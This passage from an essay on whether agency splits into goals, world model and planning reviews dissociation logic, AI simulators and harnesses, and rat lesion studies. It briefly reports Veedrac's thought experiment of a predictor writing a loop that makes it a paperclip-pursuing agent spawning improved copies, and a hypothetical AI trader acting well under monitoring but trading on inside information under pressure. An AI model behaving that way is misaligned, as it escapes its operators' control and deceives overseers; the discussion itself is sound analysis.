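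The small loss of planning in the straying copy, from 95 to 90, matters here. If the undamaged agent had scored 90 on both measures, the dial could explain all three cases:

| Setting of the dial | Goals | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Low (straying copy) | 20 | 90 |
| Middle (undamaged agent) | 90 | 90 |
| High (meandering copy) | 90 | 20 |

Ganis and Chater's drawing network has an adjustable parameter of this kind. A double dissociation is striking when the spared ability is fully intact, but a slight impairment of that ability can be better evidence against a single parameter, provided the impairment is real.

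Researchers can also plot one score against the other across many conditions, a method called state-trace analysis. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) shows that the method works even if the functions linking the underlying quantity to the scores are not monotonic. If only one quantity varies, the points lie on a single curve, however much it bends. If two quantities vary freely, the points can fill an area. Some curve will always fit three points, so researchers who don't assume monotonic functions need many more conditions to rule out a single quantity.

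*State-trace analysis* (2020), a reply to criticism of the method, reports that Stephens, Matzke and Hayes reanalysed studies of reasoning and category learning. They found that a single underlying variable could explain many of the dissociations that researchers had taken as evidence for distinct processes.

Two quantities may belong to one system even when they vary. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, trained a small network to predict sequences of left and right flashes. For some copies, the third flash in each group of three was on the same side as the first, and for others it was on the opposite side. They plotted learning of one rule against learning of the other at seven stages of training, using slow and fast learning rates. The two rates gave two separate curves, which researchers would normally take as a sign of two processes.

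Yet the network was the same apart from its learning rate. Two quantities varied, the amount of training and the speed of learning, but neither was a separate mechanism for one of the rules. Ashby and Bamber therefore hold that state-trace analysis can show how many quantities vary but not how many systems there are.

### Two processes that depend on each other

Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association requires processes that are functionally independent, meaning that neither is fixed by the other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, refute this with a counterexample. One score adds two processes together, and the second process depends entirely on the first:

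*t*₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ and *p*₂ = −*p*₁², so *t*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₁².

The score *t*₁ rises with each process, and *p*₂ falls as *p*₁ increases from zero, so every function in the example is monotonic. But the combined effect of *p*₁ on *t*₁, directly and through *p*₂, changes direction when *p*₁ reaches 0.5. If the other score, *t*₂, equals *p*₁, the result is a reversed association.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *t*₁ | *t*₂ |
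|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Kadlec and van Rooij also require that neither process is ever negative, which contradicts their formula. Adding 1 to *p*₂ removes the conflict as long as *p*₁ stays between 0 and 1, and moves the curve up without changing its shape.

The navigating agent could have a link of this kind. Searching further ahead might take up more and more of the memory that holds the target, so that the strength of its hold on the target depended entirely on how far it searched. How much a reversed association excludes therefore depends on what the researcher is willing to assume:

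| Assumption | What a reversed association rules out |
|---|---|
| The scores may depend on the processes in any way | Nothing |
| Both scores are monotonic functions of the processes | A single process |
| In addition, each score depends on only one process, and any link between the processes is monotonic | A single process, and two processes of which one fixes the other |
| All the functions, including any link between the processes, rise together or fall together | The same two possibilities, even if the tasks share processes |

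If the last assumption holds, a crossover would rule out a single process, as in Shallice's argument. The counterexample violates that assumption because one process falls as the other rises.

Kadlec and van Rooij maintain that two linked processes are still two processes. That may be enough for a psychologist studying what happens inside a task, but splitting agency also requires the components to vary separately.

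### Two modules that serve both tasks

Two tasks can cross over even if both use the same two modules, as in Glymour's example of naming rectangles and ovals. Suppose the navigating agent has a memory and a search procedure. To head for its target, it must remember the target and search for a street that leads there. To take a short route, it must remember the streets and search for the best sequence. The two scores might need these amounts of each module to stay high:

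| | Memory needed | Search capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal score | 80% | 30% |
| Planning score | 30% | 80% |

Halving the memory could then reduce the goal score to 20 and leave the planning score at 90. Halving the search capacity could instead lower the planning score and leave the goal score high. These results correctly show that no single resource explains both scores, but each part still serves both tasks, as in Plaut's reading network.

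Heavier damage would help reveal the sharing. If the researcher reduced the memory to 10 per cent, the planning score would collapse too. If the researcher removed the memory completely and planning still worked, planning could not have depended on it.

Another problem with measurements from inside a system is that they can show there is more than one process without showing where the processes are. Henson considers two brain regions whose activity shows a reversed association across three conditions. Both regions might carry out the same process but receive different inputs, because two earlier regions had already treated the conditions differently. If the later regions also sent signals back to the earlier ones, the separate processes could be anywhere in the network.

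The number of processes can also depend on the scale of the description. Henson discusses a strip of cortex in which neighbouring cells respond best to slightly different tones. Three tones could produce a reversed association between two places on the strip. Someone describing the cells would say the two places do different jobs, but someone describing the whole strip could say it has one job, registering pitch.

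### Statistical criteria

A pattern can rule out a single system only if the differences in it are real. Researchers traditionally accepted a dissociation if a patient scored below the normal range on one task and within it on the other. This is a poor test near the edge of the range. Suppose an agent is equally impaired at goals and planning, and both of its true scores lie exactly on the cut-off. Each measured score is then equally likely to fall above or below the cut-off because of measurement error. If the errors are independent, the two scores will fall on opposite sides half the time, and the researcher will find a dissociation that doesn't exist.

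*Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) added the requirement that the patient's scores on the two tasks differ significantly from each other. Under Crawford and Garthwaite's revised criteria, a classical dissociation, in which one ability is normal, requires the patient to score significantly below healthy controls on one task but not on the other. The gap between the patient's two scores must also be unusual compared with the same gap in the controls.

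To measure the gap, researchers first convert each score to a number *z*, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the controls' average. Let *r* now be the correlation between the two scores among the controls. Leaving out a correction for small control groups, the test uses

*D* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) ÷ √(2 − 2*r*).

The correlation between the two scores greatly affects how unusual a gap is. Suppose a damaged agent's goal and planning scores are one standard deviation apart. If the scores of undamaged agents are uncorrelated, *D* is 0.71, and about 48 per cent of undamaged agents have a gap at least as large. If the correlation is 0.9, *D* is 2.24, and only about 2.5 per cent do. These percentages assume the scores are normally distributed.

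In simulations of patients with exactly equal deficits on two tasks, the older criteria falsely indicated some kind of dissociation in up to 55 per cent of cases. In another set of simulations, the revised criteria had an error rate of between 1.3 and 6.7 per cent.

Ignoring the correlation can also hide real dissociations. Bates and colleagues compared several definitions of a dissociation in two large groups of patients, using pairs of tests with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. Definitions that ignored the correlation could miss many unusual patients, especially when the tests were highly correlated. A patient with two middling scores may have a combination that hardly anyone else has, whereas two very low scores may be typical of people with severe damage.

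*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes dropping the requirement for a clear deficit and requiring only a significant difference between tasks, which would make dissociations easier to detect. This might help find single dissociations, but to prove a crossover, the straying copy must do reliably better than the meandering copy at planning and reliably worse at goals.

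Researchers can test a program thousands of times, so measurement error need not be a serious problem. They would still need a control group, because copies trained from different random settings may end up with different strengths, and a gap between goals and planning might be common among undamaged copies.

### Scores that mix goals and planning

So far we have assumed that each of the agent's two scores measures what its name suggests. In practice this is the hardest condition to meet, because nearly every task that shows what an agent is trying to do also requires the agent to work out how to do it.

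The simplest measure would be how often the agent reaches its target by a short route. If errors in choosing the target and errors in planning are independent, the straying copy succeeds on 20 per cent of 90 per cent of trials, and the meandering copy on 90 per cent of 20 per cent. Both therefore succeed on 18 per cent of trials, despite having opposite problems. Henson argues that even a crossover interaction between two experimental factors on a single measure can come from one module.

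Using two scores helps only if the researcher can tell where the agent is heading. Suppose the bakery is behind a wall, and the quickest route starts in the direction of the library. An observer who records only the agent's first few steps may decide that it is heading for the wrong place. A poor planner that walked straight into the wall would get a better goal score. Better planning would then lower the goal score, breaking the assumption that all the functions run in the same direction. A crossover between these scores could therefore come from a change in planning alone.

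The planning score has the opposite weakness. An agent might take the shortest route towards the bakery, change its goal to the library halfway, and take the shortest route there. An observer who noticed only where it finished would record a long detour and attribute it to poor planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that watching more journeys would not show whether the agent had planned badly or changed its goal without some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

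A researcher can make the goal score depend less on planning by testing the agent in an open square, where every target is in view and no route needs planning. Planning is harder to isolate, because every route needs a destination. The researcher could ask the agent to describe a route between two named places without travelling it, but the agent would still have to keep the right destination in memory while it searched. The same difficulty arises in experiments on real networks that navigate mazes.

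## Whether whole systems count as evidence: simulators, game engines and agent software

An agent's goals and its planning are hard to measure separately because both show up in the same behaviour. Comparing whole machines seems to avoid this problem. A weather model has a world model but no goal, since it predicts storms without trying to cause or prevent them. A thermostat has a modest kind of goal, keeping a room at 20 degrees, but it predicts nothing and has hardly any world model. Many arguments for splitting agency rest on pairs like this, and the most discussed example comes from language models.

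### Simulators and simulacra

A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. To write new text, software picks a word from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. In 2022 some AI researchers began to call a model with only this training a simulator, and to call the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra.

People who describe language models as simulators compare the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock rolling downhill and a student taking an exam, but only the student wants to pass, and a wrong answer is the student's failure rather than a failure of physics. Similarly, a model can continue a story in which a detective and a thief want opposite things, and it can write the detective's failure as readily as the thief's. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier made a similar point about GPT-3. He saw no sign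 that it had goals beyond completing text, and suggested that it might be an engine that could drive many different agents.

The prediction orthogonality thesis is the more exact claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a model must predict chess well to simulate a grandmaster, and such a model can also simulate a beginner. The thesis follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis if agents are predictable. Like Bostrom's, it is only about which combinations of goal and skill are possible.

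The argument that the simulator itself has no goals is based on how it was trained. Training scores each prediction separately, and the model's own text has no consequences for it, so it gets no reward for making later words easier to predict or for avoiding being switched off. This also counts against the description, preferred by some long-time users of these models, of them as agents that care only about playing roles. Such an agent should want its text to be predictable, and nothing in the training encourages this. Because the argument is about incentives, it makes goals unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

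If the argument is right, a simulator is one half of a double dissociation, because it has a rich world model without goals. This depends on treating the simulator as the subject rather than the detective in the story, who has goals, knowledge and plans. Getting both halves from characters played by one model would not show a double dissociation in the model. A user could prompt it to play a character who understands everything but wants nothing, and then one who is desperate to get home but has no idea where home is. Similarly, an actor with a healthy brain can play a man with amnesia one night and a man who has lost all motivation the next, and his performances show what he thinks such people are like.

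### Training for chat and for tasks

Most people now use models that have had much more training. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer, which makes a model behave like a helpful assistant in almost every conversation. They also reward success at tasks. Supporters of the simulator account can say that chat training only determines which character appears.

*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025) allows for a mixture of agent and simulator. It contrasts agent-first systems, which use their ability to simulate as a tool, with simulator-first systems, which act as their character would. In its example of an AI stock trader, an agent-first system trades on inside information if that is the easiest way to reach its goal. A simulator-first system behaves like a fairly decent person, who usually refuses but may give way under enough pressure. An observer might struggle to tell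 the two apart, because both could behave well under close monitoring and badly under pressure.

The argument from incentives, the main reason for denying goals to the 2022 simulators, does not apply to models trained on tasks with reinforcement learning, because this training rewards them for the consequences of their text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when developers use this method on long tasks with tools, the model itself learns when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from errors.

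Such models can still simulate environments. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length could produce realistic feedback from software they had no access to. The models needed a description of the tools, a record of the interaction so far and an example of how such a task might go. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning as the last stage in training a language model to predict its surroundings, such as what a terminal will display after a given command. It then trained a separate agent inside the simulated environment. What a model is rewarded for may therefore matter more than whether its developers used reinforcement learning.

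### Game engines

An ordinary video game is a clearer case, because its programmers know which parts of the code do what. The game engine calculates how objects fall and collide. A guard's script stores a target, such as the player, and moves the guard towards it.

If a programmer deletes the script that controls a guard in a video game, barrels still roll and doors still swing, but the guard pursues nothing. If the programmer instead switches off collisions, the guard keeps the same target and walks through walls to reach it. Switching off collisions changes the guard's world rather than its knowledge of that world, so these results are not a double dissociation between a world model and goals, though they resemble one.

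The guard's knowledge is the navigation map, a separate file that lists which places connect. This gives a better test:

| Change to the game | Target stored in the script | Route the map gives between two named places |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the map | Still the player | Wrong |
| Delete the target | None | Still correct |

Both changes affect copies of the same game, so this is a real double dissociation, and it correctly identifies two parts. But it only confirms what the programmers already knew, since they wrote the script and the map separately. We learn little from it about how reliable the test is elsewhere, because double dissociations identified the wrong parts in Chater and Ganis's memory circuit, whose parts were also known.

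Learned game engines don't have such files. GameNGen, which researchers at Google presented in 2024, is a neural network that generates the shooting game Doom frame by frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world to explore from a written description. In GameNGen, the same network draws the corridor and the monster that chases the player down it, so there is no separate script to delete. Some change inside the network might stop the chase without affecting the walls, but nobody can tell whether such a change exists by looking at the game.

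*PrimeSim* (2026) describes a newer system, a learned simulator for robots. Its developers trained a robot's policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, for 200 steps entirely inside the simulator, while another program judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The policy's success rate in an ordinary physics simulator rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent. During training, the simulated world, the program judging success and the policy were separate. Afterwards the policy worked without the other two, so whatever it had learned about the world and about success was inside a single network.

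Even separate programs may depend on each other. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes a common failure in which a learning agent reaches situations that its simulator was not built for, and the simulator's responses become less realistic. The quality of the world model then depends on what the agent does, as the argument from coupling would predict.

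### Thermostats and chess programs

The opposite case needs a system that keeps its goal but has little knowledge or planning. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. When someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer, which looks like persistence. But it cannot close the window or start heating early to prepare for a cold night. *The Cartesian Cut* gives a living example of similarly simple control in the bacterium *E. coli*, which biases its swimming towards higher concentrations of useful chemicals.

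A thermostat's design assumes one thing about the world, that its switch warms the room. If an electrician connected the switch to an air conditioner, the thermostat would keep chilling a cold room. It therefore has a goal but almost no world model. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which requires a world model only in agents that can achieve many different goals over several steps. People also disagree about whether a set temperature is a goal at all.

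A more advanced heating controller makes a fairer comparison. It learns how fast the house warms up and switches on at five in the morning to reach 20 degrees by seven. Without its forecasts, it becomes an ordinary thermostat, which heats the house to the same temperature but reaches it late. Without its target, it can still forecast how warm the house would be if the heating came on at five. Both faults occur in the same device, so the comparison supports a claim about how that device works.

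A traditional chess program has a search, which looks ahead, and an evaluation, which scores a position at a glance. Let *E*(*s*) be the evaluation of position *s* for the player about to move. The program's value for the position after looking *d* moves ahead is

*V*₀(*s*) = *E*(*s*), and *V*_d(*s*) = the largest value of −*V*_(d−1)(*s*′) over all positions *s*′ that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Checkmate gets an extreme value whatever the evaluation.

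| Program | Scores positions like the original | Finds a forced checkmate three moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Search cut to a single move | Yes | Rarely, and by luck |
| Evaluation set to zero for every unfinished game | No | Yes, if it searches deeply enough |

The program with the blank evaluation still aims at checkmate and will play it whenever its search finds one, so this is not a double dissociation between planning and goals. The program has lost its knowledge of which positions tend to lead to checkmate, and that knowledge is part of its world model. To change the goal, a programmer would have to change the value of checkmate itself. The old evaluation would then be misleading, because it estimates how close the program is to a goal it no longer has.

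Planning can also move from the search to the evaluation. An engineer can train an evaluation on the results of long searches, and a program that uses it may play well while looking only one move ahead. Removing the search from that program would do little harm, but its good moves would still depend on the planning done in those earlier searches.

### What differently built machines can show

The weather model and the thermostat are different machines, not damaged copies of the same one, so the universality assumption fails. Like the paper atlas, they show that components can exist separately, but they don't show how any particular agent works.

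Weather models and thermostats would exist whether or not a dog has separate mechanisms for its goals and its world model. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is about one, so they provide almost no evidence about dogs, and adding more machines of this kind would not help.

Simulators count against the claim that a world model is impossible without goals. Someone who shares Dennett's view could reply that a weather model makes predictions but has no beliefs, since nothing matters to it. That disagreement is about what "belief" means, so a better weather model would not resolve it.

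### A loop around a predictor

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* raises a different problem. It may take very little to turn a predictor with no goals into part of an agent that has them.

Veedrac imagines a powerful text model with no wants, no memory between uses and no ability to think for more than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model replies with a script of a few lines, which works as follows:

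1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write a program that carries it out.
3. It runs each program.

The model only had to identify becoming an agent as an effective way to get paperclips; it didn't need a hidden wish to become one. In the story, the user doesn't run the script. Veedrac thinks that if the user did, it might crash or place a lot of orders. It might also lead copies of the model to write better versions of the script, until together they pursued paperclips far more effectively than any single answer could.

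This is a thought experiment, and its more dramatic endings assume that a long chain of generated programs keeps working. The less dramatic part is enough for the question of splitting agency. The goal is a phrase at the top of the script, a few lines of code provide the capacity to act, and the model supplies the knowledge and most of the planning. This is a very clear example of components of agency assembled from different sources.

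But the example also makes the simulator a poor counterpart to a brain-damaged patient. HM's surgeon removed tissue, and no instruction could restore his ability to form new memories, whereas a sentence and a loop can give the predictor the goals it lacks. Its lack of goals may be less like a lost ability than like a taxi driver's lack of a destination before a passenger names one.

### Swapping models and harnesses

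People now run loops like Veedrac's every day. The ordinary software around a language model, called a harness or scaffold, gives it memory, tools and a loop to act in. The model writes text, which may be a plan or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out any request, adds the result to the text and determines when to retry or stop.

*The Cartesian Cut* names the boundary between model and harness after Descartes' division of mind and body, although it makes no claim about minds. A brain links prediction with the control of action through dense connections, whereas in a language model agent everything must cross the boundary as text or a similar code. Small changes in the format of that code can make the same model reliable or erratic.

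These agents are better evidence than simulators and thermostats because researchers can swap the two sides independently. They can put one model in several harnesses, or several models in one harness, and every copy is identical apart from the change they made. The universality assumption therefore holds by construction. The difficulty is that the boundary does not separate one component of agency from another:

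| Component | What the harness may supply | What the model may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The task description and the rule for stopping | Tendencies that it acquired in training |
| World model | Stored notes and records | General knowledge |
| Planning | A written plan that it displays at every turn | Reasoning about the next steps |
| Capacity to act | Tools and permissions | The skill of writing a valid request |

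The capacity to act is the easiest to isolate, because a model without tools can still describe what it would do. Goals are harder to isolate, because a bare model's answers about them may not reveal how it behaves as part of an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a harness changes a model's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, though it calls its evidence preliminary.

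Experiments that vary one side and hold the other fixed have given very different impressions of which matters more. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as finding a dose in a long patient history. They divided each average score into

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

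The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pairing does than expected from its model and harness separately. The model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation, the harness for 12, the interaction for 12 and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse on 100 programming tasks. The minimal harness did not retry or check anything, while the full one made the model check each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

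| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar ability and very different harnesses, whereas Wang and colleagues used finished harnesses and a more varied set of models. A different model scored highest in each harness, which suggests an interaction between model and harness, but Kimi K2.6's lead in the middle column is only one attempt out of 200.

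The size of these effects also depends on what else varies. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32 per cent of the variation in individual results, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. The harness had more effect on how much text the models used. Kimi K3 used twice as much per solved task in one harness as in another.

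None of these percentages shows a dissociation, because each study divides up a single measure, task success. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can alter which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. To find a dissociation, researchers have to remove one part at a time and record at least two measures.

### Removing parts of the harness

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*. Their harness has a progress memory, which draws on earlier successes to suggest the stages of a task, and a feasibility memory, which checks whether each action is possible. They removed each memory in turn, without changing the model, from an agent that did 134 household tasks in a text-based world.

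| Harness | Tasks completed | Invalid actions | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both memories | 94.8% | 11.8% | 14.6 |
| No progress memory | 90.3% | 13.0% | 20.3 |
| No feasibility memory | 85.8% | 26.3% | 20.5 |
| Neither | 76.9% | 16.7% | 22.6 |

These results are only half of a double dissociation, though Wen and colleagues see a clear division of roles in them. Removing the progress memory made the agent take more steps but hardly changed its rate of invalid actions. Removing the feasibility memory worsened both measures, partly because invalid actions also count as steps. If the rates apply evenly to all runs, the agent took about 13 valid steps with both memories, 15 without the feasibility memory and 18 without the progress memory. Counting only valid steps separates the two memories better, but still not completely.

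The bottom row of the table fits the idea of separate roles less well. When the feasibility memory was already missing, removing the progress memory reduced invalid actions from 26.3 to 16.7 per cent. Apparently the progress memory leads the agent to attempt more, including things it cannot do, and the feasibility memory normally stops these attempts. The effect of removing one memory therefore depends on whether the other is present.

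In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured task completion and policy safety, meaning obedience to company policy. When they removed the part of the harness that approves each action, completion stayed at 80 per cent and policy safety fell from 95 to 90 per cent, a difference of one task out of 20. None of their removals lowered completion while leaving safety intact. Adding an early version of the harness to the model GPT-5.6-Terra did lower completion, from 55 to 35 per cent, but it also raised safety from 75 to 100 per cent. Greater caution alone could explain both changes.

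Removing a part from the harness may also leave a similar part in the model. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness in which they could switch off the written plan. Without the plan, GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner on web browser tasks, after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its score fell from 0.18 to almost zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score did not clearly change. One explanation is that Qwen could keep track of its progress without a written plan. If so, switching off the plan removed most of GPT-OSS's planning but only a duplicate of Qwen's.

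*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) examines a similar question about knowledge, whether a stronger planner can make up for the lack of a separate world model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, agents that had a separate world model averaged between one and eight tool calls per task, while the agent without one averaged about 30. That agent seems to have learned by trial what the others could predict. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself knows a great deal about how software behaves, so removing the separate world model did not leave a planner with no world model at all.

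Duplication of this kind may become more common as models take over work that harnesses used to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares published results for different harnesses on a set of programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of the tasks, depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent. The narrower range fits the prediction in *The Cartesian Cut* that control will move into the model, although the later models appeared in fewer harnesses and had less room to improve. If the prediction is right, removing a harness's planner will reveal less and less about whether planning can be separated from the rest of the agent, and researchers will have to look for the relevant damage inside the model.

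## Lesions that separate parts of agency in animals

In rats, researchers can damage parts of agency itself, not just the abilities an agent uses as tools. They can also assign lesions at random and examine the brain afterwards to see what each lesion destroyed. The rats usually come from one strain and live in the same conditions, so the universality assumption is safer for them than for patients such as HM and KF. But a rat cannot report what it wants or believes, so researchers need another way to tell whether a rat that presses a lever that delivers food is pursuing the food.

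### Belief and desire

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two requirements for goal-directed action. The animal must act on a belief that the action causes an outcome and on a desire for that outcome (*Actions and Habits*, 2018). If lever pressing is a habit instead, the sight of the lever triggers a press because food followed presses in the past, regardless of what the animal wants now.

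Behaviour can look purposeful without meeting these requirements. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always come before food. They then made every peck cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This happened twice in 40 trials. The bird pecked more after getting food for holding back, which makes no sense if it was acting on a belief about what its pecks achieved.

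The standard test for desire is outcome devaluation, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, credit to Adams and Dickinson. It works as follows:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researcher spoils the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats some.
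3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer produces any food.
4. The researcher compares its pressing with pressing for a food that has kept its value.

The third step matters because a rat that received pellets during the test could learn then that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it can hold back from pressing only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets, and that pellets are no longer worth having.

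The test for belief, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as before and changes what pressing does. The researcher starts delivering food whether or not the rat presses. The usual measure of what pressing achieves is

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press).

If a rat gets food 60 per cent of the time when it presses a lever and never when it doesn't, Δ*P*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.6. If food also comes 60 per cent of the time without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero, and a rat that notices should press less. In a stronger version of this test, pressing makes food less likely, so Δ*P* is negative.

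Even without a lesion, the two tests nearly meet Sternberg's requirement of one factor for each component, since one mainly changes desire and the other mainly changes belief. But both affect the same measure. A rat that fails the devaluation test may not know that pressing produces pellets, or it may know this but not take into account the pellets' lower value.

The rat may also lack some experience that the researcher took for granted. Heyes and Dickinson point out that when rats become thirsty instead of hungry, they change how much they work for sugar solution only if they have already had it while thirsty. Without that experience they would fail the test, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they had no goals.

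### Prelimbic and infralimbic cortex

In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau used devaluation to compare two neighbouring areas at the front of the rat's brain, the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex below it. They injected a toxin that kills nerve cells into one of these areas in each of 22 rats, and gave ten control rats a similar operation without the toxin. After excluding rats whose lesions missed the target area or spread beyond it, they had ten with prelimbic lesions and seven with infralimbic lesions.

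Each rat learned to press one lever over 20 sessions, earning about 500 rewards, and a different lever in another chamber over at most five sessions, earning 50. One lever produced food pellets and the other produced sugar solution. Before a test, the rat had free access to one of these foods for an hour. It then had 15 minutes with each lever, during which pressing produced no rewards. The table shows whether rats pressed a lever less after filling up on the food it had produced than after filling up on the other food.

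| Group | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Control rats | Pressed less | No difference |
| Prelimbic lesions | No difference | No difference |
| Infralimbic lesions | Pressed less | Pressed less |

With training, the control rats' lever pressing changed from goal-directed to habitual. Rats with prelimbic lesions pressed habitually even after little training, while rats with infralimbic lesions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. All three groups pressed at similar rates by the end of training, so neither lesion had simply made the rats sluggish.

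Killcross and Coutureau called this a double dissociation, but they measured only sensitivity to the food's value, at two levels of training, and had no separate score for the strength of a habit. A single variable, the strength of goal-directed control, could therefore produce all three rows of the table. Suppose practice gradually weakens this control, and a rat stops responding to the food's value once the control falls below some threshold. One lesion could put the rat below that threshold from the start, while the other could keep it above the threshold after 500 rewards. Ganis and Chater's drawing network lost opposite abilities in much the same way.

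The opposite effects are still good evidence that the two areas have different functions, but poor evidence that one contains goals and the other habits. Killcross and Coutureau themselves doubted that the infralimbic cortex stores habits, and suggested that it suppresses goal-directed actions so that habits stored elsewhere can take over. The statistical result was also fairly weak. The test of whether a lesion's effect depended on the amount of training gave *F*(2, 24) = 3.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 4.6 per cent of the time.

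Rats with prelimbic lesions still rejected the food they had just eaten and accepted the other one. Like the other groups, they also visited the food tray less after filling up on the food it usually held. So they still preferred one food to the other but did not apply that preference to pressing, perhaps because they had never learned which food each press produced.

All of these rats learned to press after their operations, so the results might reflect how a damaged brain learns, as in McClelland and Lupyan's simulation. Later experiments avoided this problem by switching an area off temporarily. When Coutureau and Killcross inactivated the infralimbic cortex of rats after long training, the rats' pressing became sensitive to value again. The rats had evidently still known what pressing was for while acting out of habit.

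Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, found that rats need the prelimbic cortex to learn a goal-directed action but not to perform it later. An animal with a lesion can therefore lack an ability because the lesion prevented it from learning, even if the ability doesn't depend on that area once learned.

### Two regions of the striatum

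Habits probably depend more directly on the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum of rats. They then trained the rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, in which a press earns sugar only if enough time has passed since the last reward. Pressing faster earns little extra on this schedule, and rats trained on it readily form habits.

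Yin and colleagues next made some of the rats ill after they consumed sugar. Control rats and rats with lesions learned to avoid the sugar about equally. When they returned to the lever, the control rats kept pressing, but the rats with dorsolateral lesions pressed less. A second experiment also included rats with lesions nearer the midline, in the dorsomedial striatum, and these rats kept pressing like the controls.

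That last group does not complete the double dissociation. The control rats were already pressing out of habit, so a lesion that destroyed goal-directed control would have had no visible effect. In 2005, Yin, Ostlund, Knowlton and Balleine supplied the other half by using training that leaves undamaged rats goal-directed. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum made rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation, even when it came after training.

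The opposite cases therefore come from different experiments with different kinds of training. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, a review, reports a strong consensus on each half but calls the combination a "possible double-dissociation". Another method also supports the dorsolateral half. In *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005) disrupted habits by destroying the nerve cells that supply this part of the brain with dopamine, a chemical messenger.

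The division in the striatum also appears in at least one task where the division in the cortex does not. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that the two striatal regions had opposing roles as rats learned a skilled sequence of actions. Prelimbic and infralimbic lesions made no detectable difference to learning the same sequence.

### A second system, or the same one with less knowledge

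Two formulas from reinforcement learning make the idea of a separate habit system more exact. A model-based learner works out the value *Q* of an action *a* from the outcomes it expects:

*Q*(*a*) = sum over all outcomes *o* of *P*(*o* | *a*) · *v*(*o*).

A model-free learner keeps only a running average of past rewards. After each reward *r*, it changes the average by a fraction α of the error:

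new *Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + α · (*r* − *Q*(*a*)).

If one press in 20 produces a pellet worth 1, both learners will come to value a press at about 0.05. If the rat then eats so much that a pellet is worth nothing, the first formula gives zero at once. The second still gives 0.05, because the rat has not pressed since the pellet lost its value. If α is 0.01, that value takes about 69 unrewarded presses to fall by half.

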